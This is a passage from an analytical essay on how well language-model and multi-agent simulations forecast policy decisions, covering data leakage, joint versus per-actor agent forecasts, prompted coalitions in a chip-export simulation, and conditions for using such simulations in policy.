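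To reduce leakage, they relied mainly on a version of GPT-3.5 whose training data officially ended in September 2021. When they asked it about six outcomes from 2023 or later, it answered four correctly, whether from training data or by guessing. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, got all six right. A small Qwen model got only one right, yet it could reproduce many events from after its official cutoff, so a model that answers few of these questions correctly may still have been trained on the answers.

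GPT-3.5 is also much weaker than current models, so its scores are a poor guide to what they could do. But a current model's training data is more likely to include decisions made in 2024 and 2025. Only a test on decisions made after its training would show how well it forecasts.

Failed bills are slow to enter such tests, because a bill's success is known the day it becomes law, but its failure is certain only when the legislature's term ends. For a model whose knowledge stops in January 2025, Le and colleagues found 19 usable measures, of which 18 had passed and one had failed. A forecaster who got all 18 successes right would score 1 if they also got the failure right and 0.5 if they did not.

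They have therefore recorded 68 predictions on undecided measures, which they will score after the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. This will be a proper held-out test, but if those measures pass at the same rate as the 558 bills, only one or two will become law, and the score will again depend on very few cases.

### One forecaster or many agents

GPS-Bench also tests whether simulating each actor separately helps. The model had to predict whether each measure would benefit or harm groups such as insurers, regulators and consumers. Always choosing the more common answer gave a macro-F1 of 0.39.

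| How the model made its forecast | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| One joint forecast for all groups | 0.77 |
| A separate agent for each group | 0.65 |
| Separate agents that see one another's answers once | 0.64 |
| Separate agents after three rounds of communication | 0.70 |

The joint forecast probably did best because the effects on different groups are connected. A rule that restricts online platforms may help consumers and regulators, and a forecaster who considers all the groups together can account for both effects. A typical measure materially affected about five of the 34 groups, but agents that considered only their own interests rated themselves as affected far more often.

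Communication recovered part of the loss in this test, but not in another that used a different model and 20 measures. There, separate agents scored 0.735 before they talked, and none of three communication styles raised that score. Trying to win over chosen partners lowered it to 0.65, and formal debate left it almost unchanged at 0.73.

In Green's experiments, by contrast, human role-players predicted decisions much better than people thinking alone. The tasks differed, since Green's groups had to reach a decision while GPS-Bench's agents had to judge who gains and who loses. Even so, a modeller can't assume that role-play will help agents as it helped people.

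Longer personas had mixed effects. Describing what each group wanted and feared raised one model's score from 0.64 to 0.70 and another's from 0.56 to 0.64, but lowered a third's from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding 16 examples of how earlier measures had affected similar groups brought all three scores to between 0.70 and 0.72. Fine-tuning a small model on such records raised its score from 0.60 to 0.72 on a different set of cases. Records of past effects are therefore a safer way for modellers to add detail than longer personas.

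### Coalitions on request

Multi-agent simulations can still suggest who might cooperate and on what terms, which a single forecast doesn't show. Le and colleagues simulated 13 governments, companies and other actors responding to America's 2022 restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. The agents formed 77 coalitions, none of which included both American and Chinese actors. When the researchers instructed every agent to include a rival, 37 of 72 coalitions included both, and some agreed on jointly verified limits for chips.

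Le and colleagues rightly attribute the difference to the instruction. A modeller studying a treaty like the one in *AI 2040* could make such deals common or absent by changing one line of the prompt, though negotiators might still get ideas from the proposed terms.

A simulation can identify the right actors but get the arrangement between them wrong. In one case, agents representing Nvidia and Microsoft each proposed that the two companies work together to supply computing power to American researchers. The real companies did make contributions, worth $30 million and $20 million respectively, but as two of six firms that made separate commitments to one federal programme.

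### The public and politicians in 48 decisions

An appendix describes an earlier system that more closely resembles a typical AI scenario. Language-model agents play politicians who want to be re-elected, voters who worry about jobs and personal safety, and companies that want profit. Each agent reports its position on a proposed measure and how much it cares about AI. A government agent then weights these answers by electoral power and estimates the probability that the measure will pass.

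The researchers tested this system on 48 real AI governance decisions from 2023 to 2025, described without names. It was right about 37 of them, or 77%. Accuracy was 95% when the incentives clearly favoured one outcome and 66% in harder cases. If the real outcome was partial or still pending, any forecast between 25% and 75% counted as correct.

The system's average squared error was 0.11. A forecaster who said 50% every time would have an error of about 0.20 on the 28 of 48 cases listed in the appendix. The system therefore did considerably better than that baseline, provided it hadn't memorized the answers.

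Removing names doesn't rule out memorisation. One description, of a safety-testing and liability bill in a state with a large AI industry, is easy to recognise as California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. To check for memorisation, the researchers reversed the incentives in five real cases, and the forecasts reversed too. They also invented eight cases, and the system gave the expected answer in all of them. These checks show that the system responds to the incentives in a description. But the researchers chose the right answers for the invented cases, so agreement there shows only that the system's answers fit their theory of politics.

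Like the famous historical episodes, the 48 decisions overrepresent measures that got far enough to attract attention. Of the 28 listed, 13 ended in adoption, compared with 14 of the 558 bills in Congress.

The system also estimated the chance that a policy would be adopted, a number scenario writers often want. It gave a licence requirement for training advanced AI an 8% chance in normal conditions and an 82% chance after an AI attack on the power grid. A much lighter rule, which only required companies to report large training runs, rose from 18% to 82%. The system also gave 82% to an executive order and a ban on AI voices in unsolicited calls, so it probably wasn't distinguishing finely between cases.

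Le and colleagues describe the 82% as a scenario estimate and not an empirical prediction, and they now regard the 48-decision test as superseded. A modeller could reasonably use such a system to list reasons a shock might matter. But countries responded very differently to the Fukushima accident, which is a strong reason not to treat 82% as the chance that any government would act.

### Conditions for use in policy

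Luo and colleagues argue that even an accurate simulation can do harm. A model of how a crowd behaves can help officials plan an evacuation or help an attacker cause more panic. Similarly, a tool like POSIM could help a government answer the public's complaints or find the most effective way to quieten them.

Luo and colleagues set three conditions for using such simulations in policy. One is that policymakers should not treat a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical finding. Past discrimination shapes the historical data, so a model can match the data and still misrepresent the group. Once an official document includes the result, later modellers may calibrate their work to it. Luo and colleagues want developers to check such simulations against the group's own accounts and to state what the model can't capture.

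They also oppose simulating a population without its participation. People should help choose the scenarios and outcomes before anyone builds the model, and be able to challenge its conclusions before they inform a policy. Barnett and colleagues partly met this standard by using measures that members of the public had proposed and rated, although those people were recruited online and were not a representative sample.

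The remaining condition is accountability. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who checked the results. Whoever pays for a simulation should not control its validation, and the people it affects need a formal way to contest its use.

A simulation could meet most of these conditions and still forecast badly. Participation is also harder to arrange when the population is a whole country and the event involves AI systems that don't exist yet, since nobody has experience of them. Anthis and colleagues' case for exploratory work is compatible with the conditions because they apply mainly when a result is about to influence a decision.

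Independent validation is the condition that would most improve accuracy, and it should include a comparison with the simplest available baseline. Le and colleagues reported that a language model predicted the fate of AI measures with a balanced accuracy of 0.80, and that knowing only the jurisdiction gave 0.86. Without the second figure, the model's result would have looked impressive.
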